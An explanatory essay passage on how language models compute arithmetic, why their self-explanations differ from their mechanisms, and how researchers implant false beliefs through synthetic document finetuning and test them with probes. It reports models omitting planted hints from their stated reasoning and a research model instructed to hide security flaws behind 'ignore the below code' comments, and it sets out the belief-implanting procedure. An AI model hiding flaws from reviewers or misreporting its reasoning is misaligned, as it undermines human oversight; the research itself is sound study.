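The model also couldn't do the same arithmetic when the problem explicitly asked for a remainder after division by 12, although it answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the gap was a year or less. So it had a method that worked for one form of the problem but couldn't apply it to the other.

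To change the model's answers by moving it around the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size. Most of the work took place at Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose account of it, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

The circle of months is a warning against reading a model's method from the patterns in its activity. The circle is there, and a probe can find it, but the model doesn't use it to do the sum. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined how often this kind of thing happens in addition and multiplication, using the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the spiral. They asked four questions about each quantity:

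- Can a probe read the quantity from the model's activity?
- Does the activity form a definite shape, such as a spiral?
- Does the shape belong to this quantity, or to a related one?
- Does changing the shape change the answer?

The question about related quantities matters because the numbers in a calculation depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the answer's last digit may be detecting the 21. Probes could read the quantity in 89% of cases. Kumar and colleagues could test which quantity the shape belonged to in 1,330 cases. In 81% of these, the shape came from a related quantity, and only 46 cases passed all four tests. They consider this count conservative. Shapes from related quantities affected the answer about as often as the others, so the spirals aren't necessarily useless, but finding a number inside a model falls well short of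 showing how the model uses it.

No account yet covers all of these findings. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

### What happens to the carried one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, neither of which contains an obvious step for carrying. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and contains a memorised entry for 6 and 9 that gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

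In the model, the rough estimate determines whether the answer is 85 or 95, whereas in the school method the carried 1 does. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two paths.

Lindsey and colleagues supported the path for last digits with an intervention. The model used the same part of its addition mechanism, the entry for 6 and 9, to predict the year of volume 36 in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where no sum was visible. The journal began the year after 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

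The researchers' method replaces parts of the model with simpler components that people can interpret. It gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing, so it could have missed some carrying. But the two paths the researchers found would be hard to explain if the model carried in the way its own explanation describes.

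Longer numbers make the school method even harder to follow. People carry from right to left, but a language model that writes only the answer starts with the leftmost digit. It has to compute whether a 1 will be carried into that column before it has written any of the digits to the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models handle this by checking only the next column to the right.

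When adding two numbers, this shortcut leaves the carry in doubt only if the digits in the next column add up to 9, which happens for one in ten pairs of random digits. With three numbers, the carry is in doubt if those digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens for one in five sets of random digits. Baeumel and colleagues found that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

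Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different account, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. They think the model treats the carry as a matter of degree. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Their combined push on the hundreds column is:

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The true carry is 1, the whole-number part of 1.51, so the first digit of the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the push with some error. An estimate of 1.45 instead of 1.51 would still give a carry of 1, but if the true value is 1.01 and the estimate is 0.98, the carry becomes 0 and the digit is one too low.

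The model's mistakes fit this proposal. Its internal activity changed smoothly as the push increased, and its errors clustered where the push was close to a whole number. Probes could often recover the correct digit from the model's activity even when it wrote a wrong one, and the researchers used such signals to correct many of its errors. They assumed that the model adds each column correctly and errs only in the carry, and they checked this assumption separately. A model that looked one column ahead would make errors in many of the same sums, because the push is usually close to a whole number when the next column leaves the carry in doubt.

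A model can correctly state the school rule for addition, in which a carry is always a whole number, while its weights compute something more like a graded tendency to carry. Even a small network that learns only addition may only approximate the rule. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four more columns.

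### Why the explanation differs from the mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums because training favoured weights that gave the right answers. Suppose a textbook says that a student got 95 because she carried the 1. The loss falls if the model gives "carried" a high probability at that point, whether or not the model itself carries when it adds. No textbook describes adding by combining a rough estimate with a last digit from a memorised table, so imitation wouldn't teach the model to give this explanation even if it were true.

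The reply about carrying is a good proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and is wrong only as a report of what happened inside the model. Nothing suggests that the model knew its real method and hid it, so the evidence doesn't support calling the reply a lie.

The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always came first. Models followed the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their choice. In other experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in their reasoning only a minority of the time.

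Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately, but not consistently, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report should count as introspection only if the internal process it describes helped cause it. To apply this criterion to addition, one could replace the entry for 6 and 9 and ask the model how it got its new answer. If it still described the school method, its explanation would not depend on how it had added.

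Another approach is to train models to describe their own workings, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). This is promising because models trained this way explain their own activity better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether this shows introspection, since a model's activity is already in the format it uses, while another model would first have to learn to translate it. That objection may not matter much to someone who only wants accurate reports.

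### When written steps produce the answer

Claude wrote its explanation after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have caused the answer. When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, it can use the school method to reach the answer. Once it has written "carry 1", the 1 is part of its input for the next step. The model can also start with the units column, so it no longer has to guess the carry from the columns to the right. If it then uses the written 1 to add the tens, it is carrying in much the same sense as a child with a pencil.

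Written steps may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 could count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and DeepSeek-V3 couldn't, although the two models differ in other ways.

A more direct test is to change a model's written steps and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The model relied heavily on its written steps in some tasks and largely ignored them in others. On most of the tasks, larger models relied on them less. This suggests that written steps matter most when a model can't get the answer without them. A current model can probably add 36 and 59 without writing out the carry, so a written carry may not affect its answer. It is more likely to need the written carry when it adds several ten-digit numbers.

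The experiments with planted hints fit this pattern. A model that takes its answer from a hint doesn't need its reasoning to find that answer, so the reasoning can leave out the hint and still reach the same answer.

Even when the written steps do cause the answer, the model needs unwritten computation to connect them. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" still has to produce the 15, perhaps from the same memorised entry it uses when it answers directly. It also has to determine that the carrying rule applies to this 15. It could write another rule for when to carry, but it would then have to apply that rule too.

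### The Tortoise and the missing step

Lewis Carroll described this problem in a short dialogue of 1895, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Achilles shows the Tortoise an argument from geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant one more statement: (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write C down and accepts it, but still does not accept Z. So Achilles asks him to grant that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and still does not accept Z. Months later, Achilles is still writing down new statements of this kind, and his notebook is almost full.

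Every statement that Achilles adds is true, and the Tortoise accepts them all. Achilles's mistake is to treat the rule that leads from A and B to Z as another premise. However many premises there are, someone still has to draw the conclusion from them. Agreeing with a sentence about a rule of inference is therefore not enough to accept the rule, because accepting it requires being disposed to draw the conclusion.

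Logicians build this distinction into a theorem prover, which has rules of inference as well as axioms. A prover with a million axioms and no rules would never derive anything new. The threshold unit that performs modus ponens also keeps the two separate, since it receives the sentence "if P then Q" as an input, while modus ponens itself consists of the unit's weights, threshold and connections. Adding a third input for the sentence "modus ponens is valid" would not replace any of these.

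Unlike the Tortoise, a language model will often follow a new rule that a user writes in the prompt, because training has given it a general disposition to act on instructions. Stating a rule can therefore change what a model does, but only through dispositions it already has. Without them, stating the rule doesn't help much. Llama could do sums with months but failed when asked for the same remainders explicitly. Some models add well in base ten but badly in an unfamiliar base, even though they can state the carrying rule, which covers both.

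None of this settles which rule a model is disposed to follow when two rules agree on every sum anyone has tried, a problem the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. But it does affect what counts as teaching a model false arithmetic. A developer might train a model to say that you carry 2 whenever a column reaches ten, and the model might still add correctly. Another model might recite the school rule perfectly while adding one to every total. We would have to test both models on sums to find out which one had the false belief.

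## Can a language model that knows arithmetic be made to believe a mathematical falsehood?

Unlike a small network trained only on wrong sums, a modern language model has seen correct arithmetic in many documents, so training it to believe a mathematical falsehood means overcoming what it already knows. Researchers have a method for implanting false claims in such models that works well for invented news stories. They have also tried it on the mathematical claim that the results of calculations depend on where in the world you are.

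Researchers use probes as well as questions to test whether a model has come to believe a falsehood, because the model can give a false answer while its internal activity still represents the truth.

### How a truth probe works

To make a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true and others they know to be false, and record its activity at one layer as a list of numbers. They average the activity over each group and subtract one average from the other:

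w = mean activity on true statements − mean activity on false statements

The result, w, is a direction that points from "false" towards "true". The probe scores a new statement with activity a as σ(w·a). The dot product w·a is the sum of each number in w multiplied by the matching number in a. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1, which is above 0.5 when the sum is above zero.

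Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which average 2 and 1 on true statements and −2 and 1 on false ones. Then w is (4, 0). For a new statement with activity (0.5, 3), w·a is 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the probe classifies the statement as true. A statement with activity (−0.5, 3) scores 0.12, so the probe classifies it as false. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for true and false statements.

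A probe is more convincing if it works on subjects that its training statements didn't cover. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study of two Llama models, trained its probe on statements about Spanish words, such as the true statement that "y" means "and". The researcher then tested the larger model's probe on statements about where cities are and which of two numbers is smaller. Its average accuracy was 93.5%, so it was detecting more than whether Spanish words were translated correctly. The study also cites earlier work in which researchers shifted a model's activity along a direction like the probe's and changed which statements the model itself labelled true.

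The probe's score lies between 0 and 1 like a probability, but nothing in the calculation makes a score of 0.7 mean that the model is 70% sure. The probe may also respond to something else that differed between the two groups of statements, such as how familiar they sounded. Even when a probe finds information about truth in a model's activity, the model may not use it, just as Llama did not use its circle of months to do sums.

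### Wrong sums on cue

In 2023, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose tested probes on "quirky" models, which they had trained to make systematic errors in addition when a particular name appeared in the prompt and to add correctly otherwise. Even when the name appeared and the model gave wrong answers, probes could largely separate right sums from wrong ones.

Under the reliance standard, these models don't believe the wrong sums, since removing a name from the prompt is enough to make them answer correctly. The probes support the same conclusion. The training seems to have taught the models when to give a wrong answer while leaving their knowledge of addition intact. Making a model believe a falsehood therefore requires training that changes what it represents as true as well as what it writes.

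### Writing a world in which the claim is true

The most successful method so far is synthetic document finetuning, the training on machine-written documents that came up earlier. Slocum and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, evidence and consequences. For the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description has to settle whether a year on Earth still has the same length.
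2. A language model listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then thought of specific documents of each kind.
3. The language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and criticised and revised them.
4. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
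5. They trained the target model to predict the text, as in pre-training.

None of the documents is a conversation, but the model later asserts the claim when a user asks about it in a chat. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with the description of the world helped much more. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as well but used the claim less in other tasks.

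### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility. They measured what they call belief depth, which covers how far the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally like genuine knowledge.

| Grade | Example | Why the model might resist it |
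|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | It has no data that contradict the claim |
| Event before the data end | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour | Its data contradict the claim, but the claim is conceivable |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The claim sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge |
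| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | The claim conflicts with basic science |

They compared the method with two others. The first stated the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that another model had written. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly so that, for instance, "450°F" replaces "350°F" as the temperature for baking cakes. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without its consequences.

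One of the implanted claims sounds mathematical but is about the habits of traders. It holds that they unconsciously place their orders at price levels related to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A model could believe this without making any arithmetic errors. After the training, the model built the claim into its plan for a trading program and cited it when advising a university to teach finance students psychology and neuroscience.

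On most measures, the trained models stood by the claim when challenged. Telling them that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles lowered the rate of belief only slightly. When a second model argued against the claim, the trained models often tried to persuade it, unlike models that had only been given the claim in their instructions.

More reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on the egregious claims and towards the falsehood on the more plausible ones, so longer reasoning seems to have made it favour whatever fitted the rest of its knowledge.

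The egregious claims were the main exception. The models used them less in other tasks and gave them up more easily. In the clearest example, described above, a model used the cube law to solve physics problems and then identified the law as an error in someone else's text.

The probe results also depended on how plausible the implanted claim was. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate the false claims from everything else and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Such a probe has the best possible chance of finding a trace that implanted falsehoods share. It failed on all the events after the model's training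 data ended and on three of the five earlier events, but it detected the less plausible claims.

The probe could detect a difference even if the model believed the false claim. It may have picked up a quirk of the documents, which used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues included the implanted true claims partly to control for such quirks. They also found that the probe responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which is consistent with the model treating the claim as a supposition.

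Training worked better on false claims to which the model already gave a higher probability. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims on most tests. This suggests that 2 + 2 = 5 would be especially hard to implant, since a language model would probably give it one of the lowest probabilities of any claim.

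### Mathematics that varies from place to place

The closest experiment to a mathematical falsehood comes from the work on which Slocum and colleagues built. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained several models on twelve false claims, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the claims were in their "egregiously false" group:

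- Cakes should go into an oven at 450°F, with frozen butter in the batter.
- Gravity follows an inverse-cube law.
- Astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024.
- The results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location.

Only the mathematical claim is logically false, since the derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't depend on geography. The researchers grouped claims by how strongly they expected each one to clash with what models have learned, so a logical falsehood might behave differently from the rest of its group.

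Wang and colleagues gave the models four tests of belief:

- a multiple-choice question about the details of the claim
- a multiple-choice question with the true version and the false version among the options
- an open question on the subject, where another model judged which version the answer fitted
- full descriptions of both versions, with a request to reason about which was more likely to be true

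The hardest test was choosing between the full descriptions, and scores on it fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. On the other tests, training moved the models towards the false version in every group. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models came to believe a wide range of false claims but not the most egregious ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed much the same split over gravity that Slocum and colleagues later found in Llama, so the split isn't limited to one model.

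Wang and colleagues mostly discuss the four egregious claims as a group and don't single out the mathematical one in their conclusions. The average results suggest that a model trained on the mathematical claim would answer many questions as if mathematics varied from place to place, but would be much less likely to defend that idea after comparing it with the ordinary view. However, the four claims differ a lot, so the average is weak evidence about any one of them.

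They also trained the models further on worked mathematical reasoning to see whether unrelated training would wear the beliefs away, and it did not. Mathematics is unrelated to most of the claims. But if a model has learned that mathematical results vary by location, many pages of mathematics that never mention location should count as evidence against that claim, so this training would be a much better test of that belief than of a belief about cakes.

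### Probing the location claim

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives separate results for the claim about location. The researcher trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on 80,000 documents supporting the claim. The study compared the probe's scores before and after training for the claim itself, 20 statements it would make more likely, and the negations of those statements.

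| Statements | 8B, before | 8B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that results depend on location | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Statements that the claim makes more likely | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Negations of those statements | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

In the 8-billion-weight model, the score for the mathematical claim rose by 0.54, and all the other scores in the table moved in the direction one would expect if the model believed the claim. When the researcher trained the same model to accept the wrong baking instructions, the score for the instructions rose by 0.38, but the scores for related statements hardly changed. By this measure, training instilled the mathematical claim rather well, and better than the baking instructions.

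The scores from before training are a reason for caution, though. Before either model had been trained on any of the documents, the probe already gave the claim 0.40 in the larger model and 0.68 in the smaller one. If these were degrees of belief, the smaller model would already have believed that sums probably come out differently in different places. A more natural explanation is that a probe trained on Spanish vocabulary doesn't work well on abstract statements about mathematics. There are also true statements that sound like the claim. For instance, what a written expression stands for depends on local convention, since "1.234" usually means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in Germany.

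The change in a score is more informative than its level, because any fixed bias in the probe affects the scores before and after training equally. But the change could come from familiarity. The model has been trained on 80,000 documents about location-dependent mathematics, so a probe that partly detects familiarity would score sentences about it higher. The scores for the negations fell, which counts against this explanation, since those sentences mention the same subjects.

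The study also measured whether the training affected the model's general ability to tell true statements from false ones. It used 40 simple statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). The gap between the average scores for true and false statements shows how well the probe separates them. These are the results for the larger model.

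| Further training | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Documents on location-dependent mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Documents on the new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Documents on wrong baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
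| Conversations about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Training on the mathematical falsehood shrank the gap more than any other training did, from 0.88 to 0.67. But training on ordinary mathematics problems, with nothing false in them, produced more than half of that effect, shrinking the gap to 0.75. The researcher suggests that this came from the change of subject. The documents on location-dependent mathematics changed the subject in a similar way, so the falsehood may account for only the remaining 0.08. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that a model loses its sense of what is true when it believes a logical falsehood. A fairer comparison would use 80,000 articles in the same style about mathematics being the same everywhere, but the study didn't include one.

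The gap shrank almost entirely because true statements scored lower, while the scores for false statements barely changed. So there is no sign that the model began to represent other falsehoods as true. It seemed less sure of the truths, or the probe had become worse at recognising them. Retraining the probe after the fine-tuning did not restore the gap, which rules out the simplest technical explanation, that the direction for truth had moved.

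These results come from two small models and a few dozen statements. The researcher notes that larger models tend to represent truth more clearly, so the results might differ in them.

### One model for any falsehood

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim in a marked section of its prompt. They measured its belief rate, the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about claims absent from its training, the original Qwen3-8B had a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 other false claims, and to 0.86 with 10,000 claims.

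Responses that cite the prompt as the source of a false claim count as failures under this definition of belief, so part of the rise comes from the model no longer citing it. The original model nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a false claim. In a smaller test, it acted on the claim in 30% of its responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After the training, a larger model with 27 billion weights acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of its responses, so it was mostly following the prompt.

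The model also gave up these beliefs more easily than models trained on a single claim. In one test, a user asked about the claim, said that reliable sources contradicted it, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model kept asserting the claim more often than the original model did with the same claim in its prompt, but less often than models trained on that claim alone. Egregious claims were among those it maintained least often.

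The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the model's middle layers into the words that this activity makes more likely, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. These words were common when the original model processed a false claim. In the trained model, they were about as rare for a false claim in the marked section as for a true one. This is some evidence that the trained model no longer registered the claim as false, although it might have done so in a way that the word count doesn't capture.

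The claims came from 31 fields, including mathematics. The researchers report their results by plausibility, not by field, so we can't tell whether the model accepted false mathematics as readily as false film trivia.

### Do implanted beliefs stay on the surface?

Critics of synthetic document finetuning suspect that it produces something like the attitude of a Soviet party member who learned the official claims from *Pravda* and repeated them when the occasion called for it, though it is doubtful that he believed them. Similarly, a language model may have learned to produce a false claim in suitable contexts while other parts of it still represent the truth. If the critics are right, a more capable model should abandon the belief as soon as it reflects on it.

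*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* supports the worry with a simple experiment. The researcher put a false claim about honey spoiling into the instructions of Llama 3.3 70B and told the model to pretend to believe it. Nobody would say that this model believed the claim, but it scored 100% on all four of the tests that Wang and colleagues had used. It scored the same or nearly the same when the instructions also included the prompts Wang and colleagues had used to pressure their models. A perfect score on these tests therefore can't establish that a model believes a claim.

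Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. Their model told to pretend also did well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim. The two experiments used the same model, so the wording of the instructions probably explains the difference. A model told both to pretend and to be honest must prioritise one instruction, and small changes in phrasing could decide which.

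The researchers got better evidence by fine-tuning a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction and asked about the claim, the model no longer asserted it. A model that learns a claim as part of a role seems to stop asserting it when the role ends. Ordinary synthetic document finetuning assigns no role, and the model keeps asserting the claim in its normal voice afterward. It also does so in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Teaching the model beforehand how synthetic document finetuning works made no difference.

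But a model can still act on a claim without accepting it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to believe that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", and instructed it to hide security flaws in its programs. It sometimes used such comments to hide the flaws, even though it nearly always identified the claim as false when asked to compare it with the truth.

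*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* proposes testing whether a model will keep up a pretense when doing so could harm someone. The test used a new false claim, that bleach makes a good sports drink, and questions from users who were about to drink it undiluted. Only a model that was pretending to believe the claim would be expected to drop it to prevent harm. The results weren't what the researcher expected. A commenter noted that the trained model had also done badly on the ordinary tests of belief, so it may never have learned the claim properly. The idea might suit arithmetic better. Researchers could train a model to believe a false sum, then ask it to check a drug dose that depends on that sum. If the model were only pretending, it would have a strong reason to give the correct answer.

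Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which is to train a model to tell its implanted beliefs from its genuine ones. If it learns to do this on some claims and the skill carries over to others, the model had retained the truth. Slocum and colleagues' harder probing test is similar, but it uses a separate classifier to tell the beliefs apart. By that standard, the objection fails for the most plausible invented events but remains serious for egregious claims, which include mathematical falsehoods.

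### False claims about mathematics and wrong calculations

A model that accepts a false statement about mathematics might go on calculating exactly as before, just as a person can hold an absurd theory of mathematics and still do arithmetic perfectly. Some philosophers have thought that numbers are marks on paper, and others that they exist in a timeless realm. At least one side is wrong, but both get the same answers when they add and subtract.

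This is especially likely with the claim about location, because by itself that claim doesn't give a wrong answer to any sum. It implies that 2 + 2 has a different answer in some places, but not which places or what answer. A model that believed it completely would have no particular reason to answer 5 in Lima or 3 in Oslo. The probing study scored statements and didn't ask the models to calculate anything, and Wang and colleagues' tests of belief were about the claim itself.

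Wang and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models' general abilities, using tests that for Claude 3.5 Haiku included school mathematics problems. The training had little effect on the scores of Haiku and Llama. GPT-4o-mini scored much worse, which the researchers attribute to the cruder form of training that its developer's software required. If training on the location claim also has little effect on scores, the model would say that mathematics varies from place to place while still solving problems as it did before.

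A false law of gravity comes closer to making a model calculate wrongly. If two bodies move twice as far apart, the force between them falls to a quarter under the true inverse-square law and to an eighth under the false inverse-cube law. A model that answers "an eighth" has used the implanted false formula, but its arithmetic is correct, since 2 × 2 × 2 is 8.

Researchers have also made models calculate wrongly, but by other means. The quirky models made errors when given a cue, and Krestnikov's small models learned false rules of algebra from worked examples before they had any settled knowledge to displace. Churina and colleagues planted false mathematical answers in models that probably knew the true ones, but did not report separate results for mathematics. The evidence supports the conclusion that further training can make a capable model assert a mathematical falsehood and can make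 a probe classify it as true. It does not yet include a model that knew arithmetic, learned a false sum and then relied on that sum across different tasks.

A mathematical falsehood is probably harder to implant than a false event. The method works best when all the documents agree with one description of a world, and nobody can write a complete description of a world in which 7 × 8 = 54. One document might describe a hall with seven rows of eight chairs and give the total as 54, but counting the chairs row by row in another document would give 56. A careful writer could make the documents look consistent by leaving out every such count. But the model can already add, so it could still find the error by adding seven eights.

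## Does one false belief spread through the rest of a network's reasoning?

Language models often miss even simple consequences of what they have learned, so one false belief may not spread to everything it logically affects. If a model believed 7 × 8 = 54 but could still add seven eights correctly, its beliefs would imply a contradiction. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, but the model might not draw those conclusions. Training on wrong answers in one field, including mathematics, can still change how a model behaves on logically unrelated subjects.

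### How a contradiction proves everything

Suppose someone accepts both of the sentences about Canberra from earlier. The proof that the Moon is made of cheese then takes two steps:

1. Canberra is the capital of Australia. (accepted)
2. Canberra is not the capital of Australia. (accepted)
3. Canberra is the capital of Australia, or the Moon is made of cheese. (from 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either part is true)
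4. The Moon is made of cheese. (from 3 and 2, because one of the two parts is true and it isn't the first)

Any other sentence Q could replace the one about the Moon, so contradictory premises imply every sentence. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Both steps are ordinary, and people use the second when they reason that their keys are in the coat or the car, and aren't in the coat, so they are in the car. The argument counts as valid because its premises can never be true together.

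In arithmetic, the collapse doesn't need the step with "or". Someone who accepted both 2 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4 could deduce that 5 = 4, then subtract 4 from each side to get 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by m − n and adding n gives m = n, for any numbers m and n. For example, multiplying by 5 and adding 7 gives 12 = 7.

### Why a network does not collapse

These proofs show what follows from the two sums, but a system has to carry out the steps to reach those conclusions. A theorem prover that tried every possible derivation would eventually reach 12 = 7. A neural network given "7 + 5 =" instead uses its weights to compute a score for each answer in a fixed number of layers, without searching through everything it accepts for a proof. The addition network built from a hundred threshold units is an extreme case. After we moved one of its connections, it answered 5 to 2 + 2 and 4 to 3 + 1,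 and it would keep giving those answers forever because no part of it compares one sum with another.

A language model could write out the derivation of 12 = 7 in a chain of thought, but a sensible reasoner who arrived at that result would look for the mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this point in general terms in his 1986 book *Change in View*. He distinguished implication, a relation between statements, from inference, a change in what someone believes. If my beliefs imply that the oven is off and I can see that it is on, it follows logically that I'm wrong about something, but not that I should conclude the oven is off. I would do better to give up one of the beliefs.

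Harman also pointed out that every belief has endless trivial consequences, such as "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese", and that people shouldn't clutter their minds with them. He thought someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs but sees no good way to resolve it may reasonably keep those beliefs for now and avoid drawing conclusions from the contradiction.

People often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing. The philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs in different situations, so the conflict did no harm for a while. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) argue that consistency comes in degrees, and that requiring strict consistency would rule out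 many beliefs that people sincerely express.

Still, a reasoner should draw some consequences from its beliefs. Someone who needs milk and believes the shop closes at five should leave before five. A claim that had no effect on any other answer would fail the reliance standard and wouldn't count as a belief. We therefore need to know which consequences a network draws.

### Consequences that early models missed

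*Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023) tested small models of about 100 million weights on pairs of claims where the first implies the second, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". When a model got the first claim right, it also got the second right 85.6% of the time.

A model could score well on this test by learning the two facts separately rather than reasoning from one to the other, so the researchers also tested the contrapositive. Since vertebrates have brains, a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates. The models did this only 16.5% of the time. In most cases, they accepted the first claim while rejecting its consequence.

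Hase and colleagues also changed a model's answers one at a time, by further training, and recorded which other answers changed as a result. One part of their graph of these links includes claims about Middle-earth, the Chrysler Building and the film *Despicable Me 2*, and they could find no clear reason why some claims were connected and others weren't. If changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, one would expect changing A to change C, but this held for only 67% of such chains in one set of claims and 24% in another. The changes did spread, but mostly to claims with no logical connection to the original one.

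Larger models had similar trouble with deliberate edits. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) edited models' weights to change single facts, then checked whether other facts changed as they should. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also say that Prince is that man's brother and that one of Prince's siblings has that man's profession. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit. The editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%.

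When a model failed, the edit had usually changed its answer about the related fact without correcting it. The researchers examined 200 failures for each combination of model and method, and in at least 68% of them the model gave a new wrong answer or avoided answering. In the LLaMA model, for instance, 45% of the failures after a weight edit were answers such as "unknown".

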